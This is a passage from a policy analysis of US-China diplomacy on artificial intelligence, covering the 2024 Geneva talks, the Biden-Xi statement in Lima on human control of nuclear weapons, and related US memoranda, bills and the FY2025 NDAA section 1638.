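Specialists who commented in the following weeks mostly thought the meeting had been worthwhile, but didn't claim that it had achieved much. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, wrote in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that both governments had set low expectations, but that meeting at all was a positive sign and a precedent for later talks, which he wanted to cover human control of nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but considered it a success given how tense relations were.

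Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave one of the clearest American defenses of the talks. In the same week as the Geneva meeting, he was in Thailand for unofficial, or "Track 2", talks on military AI between American and Chinese experts, many of them former officials. Before leaving, he told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that he hoped the unofficial talks would inform "more and more official talks". He understood why people were pessimistic and said he could be cynical himself, but he thought the two countries ought to try.

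Another participant, a former senior American official, described what those experts had learned since they took up AI around 2018. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill a pilot from another. The players soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident. The official said this persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough and that they would have to discuss details such as testing standards and accident investigations. The group took years to reach that conclusion, so it is less surprising that officials meeting for the first time did not reach it in seven hours.

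Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official who ran the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University, was less enthusiastic about the talks. "It's not about the meeting," she said in an article that the institute excerpted as *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024). She measured success by whether the United States and its allies innovated faster and set the rules. She did not call for an end to the talks, but by that measure a meeting like this one hardly matters.

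Two years later, when Trump's government was considering AI talks of its own, four people who had attended the Geneva talks gave the Los Angeles Times a much harsher verdict. They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls.

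Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blamed the choice of delegates. He wrote that the United States had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China had brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also called the meeting "a mismatch". In the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the institution who had worked on China in Barack Obama's White House, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

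These accounts simplify a real mismatch. The Chinese delegation included officials who dealt with AI, from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator that wrote China's AI rules. The difference was that a diplomat responsible for relations with America led them. On the American side, Chhabra and Center held policy jobs and were not engineers. MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the meeting focused on military applications of AI, which fits neither government's account. An American official had told Han that the two sides discussed the agenda several times beforehand. If so, the problem was probably less a lack of preparation than a disagreement that preparation did not resolve.

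Singer, MacCarthy, Schonander and Hass all wanted new talks in 2026. They had some reason to stress how badly the first round had gone, since that made it easier to argue that a better-planned round could succeed. But the people who attended had no obvious reason to exaggerate their disappointment, and their description matches the complaint in Beijing's account.

### Why the delegations never met again

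Both governments expected a second round. American officials had described Geneva as groundwork for later meetings. In June, Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the United States wanted to continue the talks, according to China-US Focus's *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

In late August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi near Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) lists a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time" among the things they agreed on. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. The American wording on AI was vaguer than the Chinese, the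 reverse of what had happened at Woodside.

The same sentence of the Chinese account lists a video call between military commanders. They held that call in September, but the AI delegations never met again under Biden.

Sullivan gave his own explanation to the Los Angeles Times in 2026. He believed that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted to cooperate on AI but saw it as a long-term process and were much less worried than the Americans were. China's companies were concentrating on practical uses of AI, so talk of losing control over very advanced systems seemed abstract to them. He added that Chinese officials "naturally" suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on any capability.

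Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that the Chinese were really uninterested in the most advanced AI or ignorant of its dangers. According to the same article, Beijing often claims to be behind and uses the claim to win concessions. Remler's view differs from Sullivan's, but both may be right about different Chinese officials.

Chinese officials had little to gain from returning, whatever they believed about the risks. According to China-US Focus, the delegation had tried to get the technology limits eased and had proposed joint research projects. Washington had publicly ruled out both before the meeting. The timing of the US election probably reduced China's incentive further. When Sullivan and Wang met in August, the election was ten weeks away and Biden was no longer a candidate, so Beijing could reasonably wait to see who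 would replace him. Sullivan said he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but they did not seem particularly interested.

Sullivan has an obvious reason to blame Beijing, and Hass criticizes the people who prepared the meeting. But none of the participants or specialists quoted here says that pressure from Congress or the American press ended the talks. The disagreement over export controls, which Democrats and Republicans both supported, is enough to explain why the talks ended.

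### Congress and the export of AI

While the officials discussed AI risk, Congress was working to keep American AI out of China. In the second half of May, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by McCaul, advanced a bipartisan bill to expand the president's power to restrict exports of certain AI systems. Existing controls dealt mainly with chips and the tools for making them. The bill could also lead to limits on Americans who help design, develop or maintain such systems abroad, according to ICAS (2024).

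The day after the Geneva meeting, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy. Among other things, it called for a framework to judge what different AI systems mean for national security and to identify the point at which export controls should apply. Martina and Hunnicutt noted that Schumer had already cited competition with China as a reason for Washington to lead in writing AI laws.

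Neither the bill nor the roadmap was a response to the talks, and supporting them did not mean opposing a meeting in Geneva. The Biden administration itself was restricting trade and investment with China while it pursued the talks. According to ICAS, the Commerce Department was drafting a rule to restrict sales of powerful AI models to China and another requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Treasury was writing limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Commerce had also just revoked licenses that let Intel and Qualcomm sell certain chips to Huawei. On the day the delegations met, Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, including one of about 100 percent on electric cars.

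This makes it hard to argue that the administration held back on technology to get the talks, as the Select Committee Republicans had accused it of doing on sanctions. It also shows why members of Congress who wanted to be tough on Chinese AI had better things to attack or vote for than a one-day meeting. In their stories on the talks, Keaten and Chan and The Washington Times mentioned lawmakers' fear of deepfakes, and Martina and Hunnicutt mentioned Schumer's plans for legislation. None of the three stories quotes a member of Congress on whether the talks were a good idea.

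Harjani warned that extending the controls from chips to software would make any further talks harder. He was probably right, because Chinese officials had spent much of the first round complaining about the existing controls.

### Winning the competition or managing it

The broader debate in Washington that spring was over whether meetings like this one served any purpose. *No Substitute for Victory*, an essay Mike Gallagher and Matt Pottinger published in Foreign Affairs in April, argued that the United States had to win its competition with China, not manage it. Gallagher left the House that month, and Pottinger had been Trump's deputy national security adviser.

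Gallagher and Pottinger thought that Biden's officials were repeating the mistake of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. In their view, détente had given Moscow time and confidence, and the Cold War ended well because Ronald Reagan abandoned the policy. They believed that Xi was hostile by conviction and that diplomacy would not reassure him. They argued that Biden's team, by seeking stability, had come to value talking more than its results. They wanted Washington to spend much more on the military, tighten limits on China's access to American technology, and accept more friction, until China's leaders gave up hope of prevailing.

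Foreign Affairs printed several replies that summer. Rush Doshi, who had recently left Biden's National Security Council, defended the administration's approach of competing hard while using diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into a war. He also saw a danger in defining victory in a way that seemed to require a different kind of government in Beijing. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, two scholars who had worked at the State Department, were more critical of confrontation itself. They worried that pursuing total victory would make conflict more likely and sacrifice cooperation that benefited Americans.

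The essay came out before the Geneva talks and was about China policy as a whole, so applying it to a meeting this small requires inference. Gallagher and Pottinger's reasoning gives two grounds for objecting. The first is that talks tempt a president to go easy on Beijing, but the record of May 2024 is evidence against this. The second, that talks lead only to more talks, is much stronger. Geneva ended with only a general wish to continue, and no second meeting followed.

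Those who favored managed competition could tolerate a lack of results. Watson had used their vocabulary in her statement, and they reasoned that a channel is worth having before there is anything urgent to discuss. The meeting required little more than sending a few officials to Switzerland. But a channel is useful only if it stays open, and this one closed after a day. Supporters of managed competition therefore had more reason to be disappointed by Geneva than those who had expected nothing from it.

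A concession on chips might have brought the Chinese back, but hardly anyone in Washington would have defended one. Even Singer, who argued for new talks in 2026, wrote that Washington should reject any exchange of "chips for safety", as it had in 2024.

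## Lima, November 2024: the statement on human control of nuclear weapons

When Biden went to Lima with two months left in office, the AI delegations had not met since May. He secured one sentence on nuclear weapons, a subject Beijing had been even less willing to discuss than AI.

### A reluctant Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a round of talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but they soon stalled. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, which draws on Reuters, reports that a senior American official publicly expressed frustration with China's response. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), also a Reuters story, describes months of American pressure on Beijing to discuss nuclear weapons at all.

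China usually replies to such pressure that the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals and should reduce theirs first. That argument doesn't apply to human control, which has nothing to do with how many warheads a country owns. But Beijing held back on this too. In May 2024 the State Department's Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match the American commitment. That September, governments at a conference in Seoul drew up a statement on military AI that also dealt with nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counts 60 signatories, including the United States, Britain and France, but not China.

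Other signs were more encouraging. Breaking Defense had reported a year earlier that Chinese officials seemed receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command, and in 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI.

Nobody has explained publicly why Beijing agreed in November after staying out in September. When a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, on the day of the meeting, he replied that he could not speak for China's decision-making (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). Another reporter said that the two sides had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance, and Sullivan did not dispute it. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

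There are two possible explanations for why Xi agreed to the sentence, though both are guesses. The simpler one is that it committed China to much less than a long document in Seoul and required no concession from him. The other is that he wanted a calm handover to Trump, and a friendly last meeting with Biden may have helped with that.

There is no sign that Biden conceded anything in exchange for the statement. In Lima, Xi again criticized the American approach to export controls, which Biden's officials called a "small yard, high fence" because it put strict limits on a small number of technologies. Sullivan told reporters that the administration would keep the controls until its term ended and would urge Trump's team to keep them too. Republicans had been able to point to the Entity List after Woodside, but they had no comparable exchange to attack after Lima.

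### The American rule of October 2024

On 24 October, three weeks before the Lima meeting, the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum on AI that was mostly about using more AI, sooner. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) quotes Sullivan's speech introducing the memorandum, in which he said that the United States had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals. He also said in the speech that Washington should be willing to talk to Beijing about the technology, to understand the risks better and correct misperceptions.

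The rule on nuclear weapons is in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It is the last of nine prohibitions, most of which protect civil liberties. It bars agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The wording is almost the same as the formula the United States had used since 2022. It covers decisions to end nuclear use as well, and a machine that mistakenly called off a retaliatory strike could also be disastrous.

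Agencies can get waivers from many of the framework's requirements, but Liang notes that they cannot get one for a prohibited use. The rule was still easy to undo, because the framework creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, and a committee of deputies at the National Security Council can change it without asking Congress.

The nuclear rule does not seem to have been the controversial part of the policy. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the policy as a whole had few real safeguards and let agencies decide how to reduce most risks. PBS News' *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise with protection* described the nuclear rule as a ban on systems that would "automate the deployment of nuclear weapons". That description leaves out the part about informing the president, which made the American rule broader than anything Xi accepted.

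### One sentence, two readouts

The White House readout from Lima covers AI in the fifth of its eight paragraphs. According to the readout, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve safety and cooperate internationally. On nuclear weapons, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them. They also called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

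China's readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), also included the sentence on nuclear weapons. In it, the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, where the American text has "affirmed". The ministry left out the leaders' agreement to address AI risks and the sentence on military AI.

About three and a half hours later, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contains both passages and also uses "affirmed" for the nuclear sentence. The first version may simply have been shorter. Reluctance seems a less likely reason for the omission. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had said in 2023 that Beijing disliked the word "responsible" in this context, and the sentence on military AI contains it, but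 the ministry would probably not have published that sentence the same day if Xi had objected to it.

The two governments therefore agreed more closely on the text than they had after Woodside, when the Chinese readout mentioned talks on AI but not its risks. They still did not issue a joint document.

Neither government's English text mentions AI in the sentence on nuclear weapons, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of Xinhua makes the connection clearer by putting the clause on human control at the end of a long sentence about AI governance.

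The word "maintain" implies that both countries already had human control, so neither was promising to change anything. The leaders affirmed a "need", which is weaker than a commitment. They did not specify which human must be in control, although the American framework refers to the president. They mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could help detect an attack, choose targets or recommend a response without conflicting with the statement.

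### How a false alarm would comply

Suppose that the military uses AI to sort the data from satellites that watch for the heat of missile launches. Engineers have had to train the software largely on simulations, because no one has ever launched a real nuclear attack with long-range missiles. One morning it mistakes sunlight reflecting off high clouds for a group of missiles leaving their silos. (Sunlight on clouds also caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.)

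Radar cannot detect distant missiles until they rise above the horizon, so for the first few minutes an empty screen does not show that the warning is mistaken. The software reports an attack with high confidence. The officer on duty has never seen it make a serious error, has very little time, and passes the warning on. The president is told that missiles will arrive in less than half an hour and may destroy American missiles in their silos. After a short conference with advisers, the president orders a launch.

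Nothing in this story conflicts with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

The American rule of October 2024 does slightly better. Its nuclear prohibition may not have prevented the disaster either, since an officer reviewed the warning and the military arguably kept a human in the loop. But the framework also has requirements for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious national security risks. A warning system seems to qualify. The military would then have to test it in realistic conditions and train its staff to resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. Agencies can ask to waive those requirements, though.

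If the military removed the officer and let the software send its warning straight to the president, it would almost certainly break the American rule, because no human would take part in an action critical to informing the decision. But it would still comply with the Lima statement.

A harder case arises when a leader orders a machine to launch nuclear weapons automatically if it detects nuclear explosions on home soil. The leader could say that a human had made the decision in advance, but most people would probably say that the machine had made it. The Lima sentence is too short to settle who decided.

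Not all specialists think it would have been safer for the two presidents to ban AI from warning systems as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* notes that AI-assisted warning could give leaders more time. It also warns that AI could make it easier to track another country's nuclear forces. A country that feared losing its ability to strike back might then build more weapons.

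*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, goes further, arguing that AI could strengthen human control in some roles. One security priority for nuclear states is controlling who has access to the weapons. The article recommends that countries start with uses where a failure would do little harm, people have time to check the results, and operators can isolate the system if it goes wrong. A launch warning, almost by definition, leaves too little time to check the results.

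A wider statement would therefore have required Washington and Beijing to agree on which uses of AI were dangerous, which they had barely begun to discuss. The problem extended beyond the two countries. SIPRI (2025) found that existing international efforts had concentrated on human control of nuclear decisions, and that no dedicated framework covered the other risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

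Neither readout provides for verification. Software is harder to inspect than missile silos because a government could change it the day after an inspection and would be very reluctant to show a rival the code that runs its nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that verification would remain "daunting even with highly intrusive inspections", and that international limits in this area are therefore unlikely.

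Verification matters less for the Lima statement than for a treaty limiting warheads, where a country could gain by hiding some. It is hard to see what Xi or an American president would gain by secretly letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But if neither side was tempted to do that, their agreement not to do it was also worth less.

### Sullivan's case for a small beginning

When a reporter asked Sullivan how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He described the risk as long-term. Two nuclear powers that were also leaders in AI had been unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", and he thought that would become more dangerous over time.

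He argued that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and that human control was a good place to start because it was so straightforward. He called the statement a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety, and said it was the first time the United States and China had made it.

Another reporter asked Sullivan whether he meant arms control. He replied that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction means ways of avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He put the Lima statement in the second category. The distinction helped him politically because it left little reason to ask which American weapons Biden had agreed to limit.

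Sullivan refused to predict any further steps. He said that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work toward them, but that China would have to decide whether it wanted to. He also admitted that Trump's team had given him no assurance that it would carry the agreement forward.

This is a reasonable defense, but it makes the statement's value depend on later events, which Sullivan could not control. At Woodside, officials had made a similar argument for the AI talks, which lasted one day. The Lima statement, however, did not need a second meeting to remain in effect, and either government could cite it later.

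### Victory, first step or farewell

The press paid more attention to this sentence than to anything the two governments had done together on AI before. At Biden's Woodside press conference, no reporter had asked about the AI talks. Reporters asked Sullivan four questions about the nuclear statement, more than on almost any other subject.

Reuters published a short report on the statement alone, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024), which quoted the readout and noted that this would be the first such declaration by the two countries. The longer Reuters story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser was more cautious, saying it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks.

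Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024), published by GZERO Media, an American outlet that covers international politics, was the most enthusiastic. It called the agreement "a big victory" for Biden and stressed that China had until then resisted making a public declaration. NPR's report, which appeared on NHPR as *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), was more restrained. It repeated Sullivan's description of the agreement as a first step and noted that Biden was about to leave office.

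Other journalists were more interested in Trump. The German broadcaster DW's *Biden, Xi Jinping meet for the last time at Peru summit* (2024) gave human control a subheading but opened with Xi's readiness to work with the next administration. Semafor's *Xi, Biden call for US-China cooperation on AI, nuclear weapons* (2024) named the subject in its headline but gave it only one sentence. The rest was mainly about the transition. It quoted a source who had told CNN that reaching agreements with Biden at this stage was dangerous for Xi. "The upside is tiny and the downside is enormous," the source said, if Trump believed the two men were stealing his thunder or tying his hands.

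That comment shows that an outgoing president can make an idea less attractive to his successor just by endorsing it, which is an unusual risk for a small agreement. The Lima statement was probably too modest to have that effect, because it constrained Trump only if he wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

Some writers made the agreement sound stronger than it was. Free Malaysia Today ran a Bloomberg story under the headline *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), although the readout contains no promise about what either country will or won't do. The difference is small, and "won't" is a fair guess at what the leaders meant. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, an analysis from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center, goes much further. It says that Biden and Xi "signed an agreement" committing both countries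 to let only a human launch a nuclear strike, but they signed nothing. A voter who relied on such accounts would have thought Biden had achieved more than he had.

The statement could compete with the other news from Lima because it was easy to understand. "Humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons" fits in a headline, and almost anyone can see why it matters, whereas the AI talks had required an explanation of what officials would discuss and why.

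### Nothing new, or new for China?

Specialists such as Joe Wang and Lyle Morris had called this an easy agreement before Biden and Xi made it. Sullivan's admission that no one was about to hand over control of nuclear weapons to AI supports their view, and if nobody disagreed with the principle, affirming it achieved very little.

Before Lima, China had passed up chances to affirm human control of nuclear weapons, including Dean's invitation in May and the Seoul statement in September. NPR reported that Lima was the first time China had made the statement. The United States had been making it since 2022.

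Both views are correct. The sentence had almost no effect on how either country runs its nuclear forces, but it was new diplomatically. The long delay in agreeing to such an obvious principle suggests that Beijing objected to discussing its nuclear weapons with Washington rather than to the principle itself, and that it relaxed this objection a little in Lima. This was a small but real gain for Biden, and harder to explain to the public than a deal to stop killer robots.

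Arms-control writers treated the statement as a minor event. Liang's article appeared in the December issue of Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. It was mostly about the October memorandum and gave the Lima meeting one sentence, which said the two leaders had "renewed their commitment" to keeping a human in the loop. "Renewed" is an odd word for something Sullivan and Reuters had described as a first, and it leaves out that novelty, which is the main reason to find the statement interesting.

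The Future of Life Institute, which wanted much stronger rules, mentioned the Lima statement in a February 2025 briefing published with the Strategic Foresight Group. The briefing lists it with other international statements from 2024 as a sign that governments were beginning to appreciate the danger, but says it was unclear whether that appreciation would grow or weaken as new governments took office. It argues for an international framework because AI systems are not predictable, reliable or verifiable.

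The Perry World House analysis used the Lima statement similarly, despite the mistake about signing. It compared AI safety with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow cooperated to avoid an accidental nuclear war despite being adversaries. It treated Lima as a precedent Trump could build on to address the dangers of the most advanced AI. Advocates of further cooperation had found little to say in favor of the Geneva talks, so a sentence Xi had personally endorsed was more useful to them.

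### Congress after the election

The Lima meeting came at an awkward time for anyone in Congress who wanted to respond to Biden's diplomacy. Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Attacking Biden no longer helped them win an election, and they would soon have more influence over China policy through Trump than by complaining about his predecessor. Trump had chosen two of their members to run that policy, Representative Mike Waltz as national security adviser and Senator Marco Rubio as secretary of state. NPR reported that Sullivan saw some continuity in their focus on the challenge from China.

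John Moolenaar of Michigan, who had succeeded Mike Gallagher as chairman of the Select Committee, introduced a bill in the week of the Lima meeting to end China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that gives Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. The bill is good evidence of his priorities, but it does not show what he thought of the nuclear statement. The following month Congress adopted its own policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the defense authorization act, which is better evidence of members' views on the principle of human control.

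Three days after the Lima meeting, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said the commissioners had approved the report unanimously and that this reflected a "strong bipartisan consensus" on China policy.

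The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) first recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a reference to the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans across all kinds of thinking and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give the industry a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, so that suppliers would have to fill its orders first.

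The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission explained its reasoning in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It argued that some technologies give a lasting advantage to whichever country develops them first, and that a country that leads in them will "tip the balance of power in its favor". It judged that the two countries were "neck-and-neck" across important technologies overall, with each ahead in some. It warned that China's progress could weaken deterrence in the Pacific if China overcame its economic problems.

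The commissioners' own evidence on AI was less alarming. They found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and the view of Alibaba's chairman that Chinese companies were at least two years behind American ones in AI. They also thought that Communist Party censorship might hold back Chinese models. This evidence could justify protecting the American lead with export controls, which the commission also recommended strengthening, but it does not obviously call for a crash program like the Manhattan Project, which the United States began for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The commissioners could answer that if the first country to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, a two-year lead is not enough to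 feel safe.

The commissioners had finished the report in October, according to Al Majalla's *What an even more hawkish China policy could look like*, so it could not have taken the Lima statement into account. But AI in nuclear command was hardly a new subject by then, and none of the 32 recommendations deals with it. The closest is a request for a classified study of China's military command, communications and surveillance systems, with options for closing any gaps in America's ability to counter them.

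Al Majalla asked a commissioner, Randall Schriver, about the agreement. Schriver, a senior Pentagon official for Asia in Trump's first term, said that such a dialogue was "a platform to discuss concerns" and to put forward what Americans considered best practices. "But the reality," he added, "is that both sides are racing."

Schriver thought the statement harmless, even slightly useful, but beside the point. Michael Wessel, a Democratic commissioner, took a similar view of talks with Beijing in general. He hoped that renewed engagement would produce results but wanted to be "realistic about China's attitude and practices". Jacob Helberg called the relationship as a whole a "techno-economic war" and wanted to restrict many more technologies than Biden had.

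The recommendation on AGI drew attention in Washington for longer than the Lima sentence did. The Washington Times (2024) covered it a week after the report came out, and in February 2025 Axios interviewed Schriver and fellow commissioner Michael Kuiken about its prospects (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). Axios found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

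The Lima statement did not rule out such a race. Congress could have funded the whole program, and the Pentagon could have used the resulting AI to advise the president during a nuclear crisis, as long as the president still decided whether to use nuclear weapons. In October, Sullivan had argued both for deploying AI faster than America's rivals and for talking to China about the risks. He and Schriver disagreed mainly about how much the talks mattered.

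## What Congress wrote into law about AI and nuclear launch

Congress could bar machines from launching American nuclear weapons without Xi Jinping's agreement, and a few members had been trying to do so since April 2023, a year and a half before the Lima statement. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted one provision on the subject, a statement of policy that did not prohibit anything, and a Senate committee had approved a ban that was not yet law.

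### The Block Nuclear Launch Act

In late April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Buck, from Colorado, was the only Republican of the four. Markey said humans alone should have the power to launch nuclear weapons, "not robots", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

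Congress often controls the military through funding, and the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) used this approach. It would have prohibited using federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "that is not subject to meaningful human control". According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the prohibition also covered systems that select targets for nuclear weapons (*Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

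The part about targets made the bill broader than the Lima statement. Suppose a president asks for options for a limited response to an attack. Software picks three sites for the president to choose from, and one is so close to the enemy's capital that its leaders will think they are the target. This complies with the Lima statement because the president still makes the decision. Whether it complies with the bill would depend on how much control officers really had over the software's list.

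The bill, led by two liberal Democrats, had support from both parties in the House but not in the Senate, where Markey's original cosponsors were Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Four House Republicans backed it by the time of the Woodside summit, according to The Washington Times.

In Markey's press release, which the Framingham Source reprinted, the sponsors said they wanted to protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy". They agreed with the Pentagon's 2022 commitment but worried that a later administration might drop it. They did not claim that anyone in the government planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the bill was hard to oppose but also easy to postpone. The Washington Times noted in November 2023 that new AI rules were not the most urgent business, because the House had just changed its leaders and the Senate was debating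 other technologies. The bill never became law, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

### A promise between leaders and a law

Markey made his main argument for a law at the screening of the film about an AI-driven war, on the day Biden met Xi in Woodside. He said nothing Xi told Biden that day was "binding on the next two presidents, which is why you need laws". Biden and Xi had just given their word, and Markey wanted a statute to make their successors keep to the existing policy. He thought it necessary whether or not the two governments reached an agreement.

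A president's informal assurance to a foreign leader does not bind the next president. Jake Sullivan conceded in Lima that Donald Trump's team had made no promises about the nuclear statement.

Congress can bind only American nuclear forces, so Markey's bill offers very little to anyone who worries more about AI in China's nuclear forces than in America's. An exchange of assurances at least involves China, however weakly.

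It is also unclear how much a law would restrain a president in a crisis. The president commands the armed forces and might have less than half an hour to respond to a reported attack. No court could rule in that time. A ban would probably matter more in the years before a crisis. Setting up an automatic launch system would require engineers, lawyers, officers and contractors, and any of them could point out that the law barred the military from operating it.

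Markey used the summit to show why his bill was needed. His points would have been just as true if Biden had secured the ban that the South China Morning Post had predicted.

### Section 1638

The only provision that became law is section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. On 23 December 2024, five weeks after he met Xi in Lima, Biden announced that he had signed the act (*Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 5009*, 2024).

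AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text. The first of its two parts is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal force, and is mostly favorable to AI. Members wrote that AI could make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, make planning more efficient, and improve the computer models that scientists use to maintain the nuclear stockpile. They added that the country must take "particular care" that its most critical strategic assets do not become easier to compromise because of AI.

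The second part is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." It lists three ways this could happen. AI could affect how the weapons function, or the checks that confirm an order came from the command authorities. It could also weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

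"Should not" is much weaker than "may not". Congress attached no penalty, spending limit or reporting requirement to this policy, so an administration could depart from it without clearly breaking the law.

The section also covers a later stage than the Biden–Xi statement, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress assumed that the president makes that decision and focused on what follows, when officers check the order and crews carry it out.

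This makes section 1638 clearer than the Lima statement on whether a leader could order a machine to launch automatically if it detects nuclear explosions at home. Even if the leader had decided in advance, no person would take a "positive" action to carry out the decision, so the arrangement would contradict the policy Congress adopted. But the law is no better than the statement on false alarms, because software that wrongly reports an attack does not change how the weapons work, whether the president's order is genuine, or what the crews have to do.

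Groups that had campaigned for such a provision made it sound stronger than it is. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls it the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command and control, and says it ensures that final authorization stays with humans. The Pentagon had adopted a broader policy two years earlier, so the provision is more accurately described as an early statement by Congress. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says Congress directed that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control", but that phrase comes from Markey's bill and does not appear in section 1638.

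Encode, an advocacy group, says it helped develop the section with the staff of both Armed Services committees. Those committees usually write their drafts in the spring and early summer, so members may well have settled on the idea before Biden went to Lima. That timing is a good enough explanation for why the section mentions neither the Lima statement nor China, and the omission shouldn't be read as a snub.

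The act authorized a year's spending for the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons program, the intelligence agencies and others. Hardly any member can have voted for or against all that because of one section on AI, so it would also be a mistake to treat the act's passage as a vote for human control.

### A law that Congress took more seriously

Trump signed the next defense authorization act, for fiscal 2026, on 18 December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the act's notable nuclear provisions, and none of them concerns AI, though a minor provision could still exist. But Congress was still interested in military AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the act's part on cyberspace includes a subtitle on AI.

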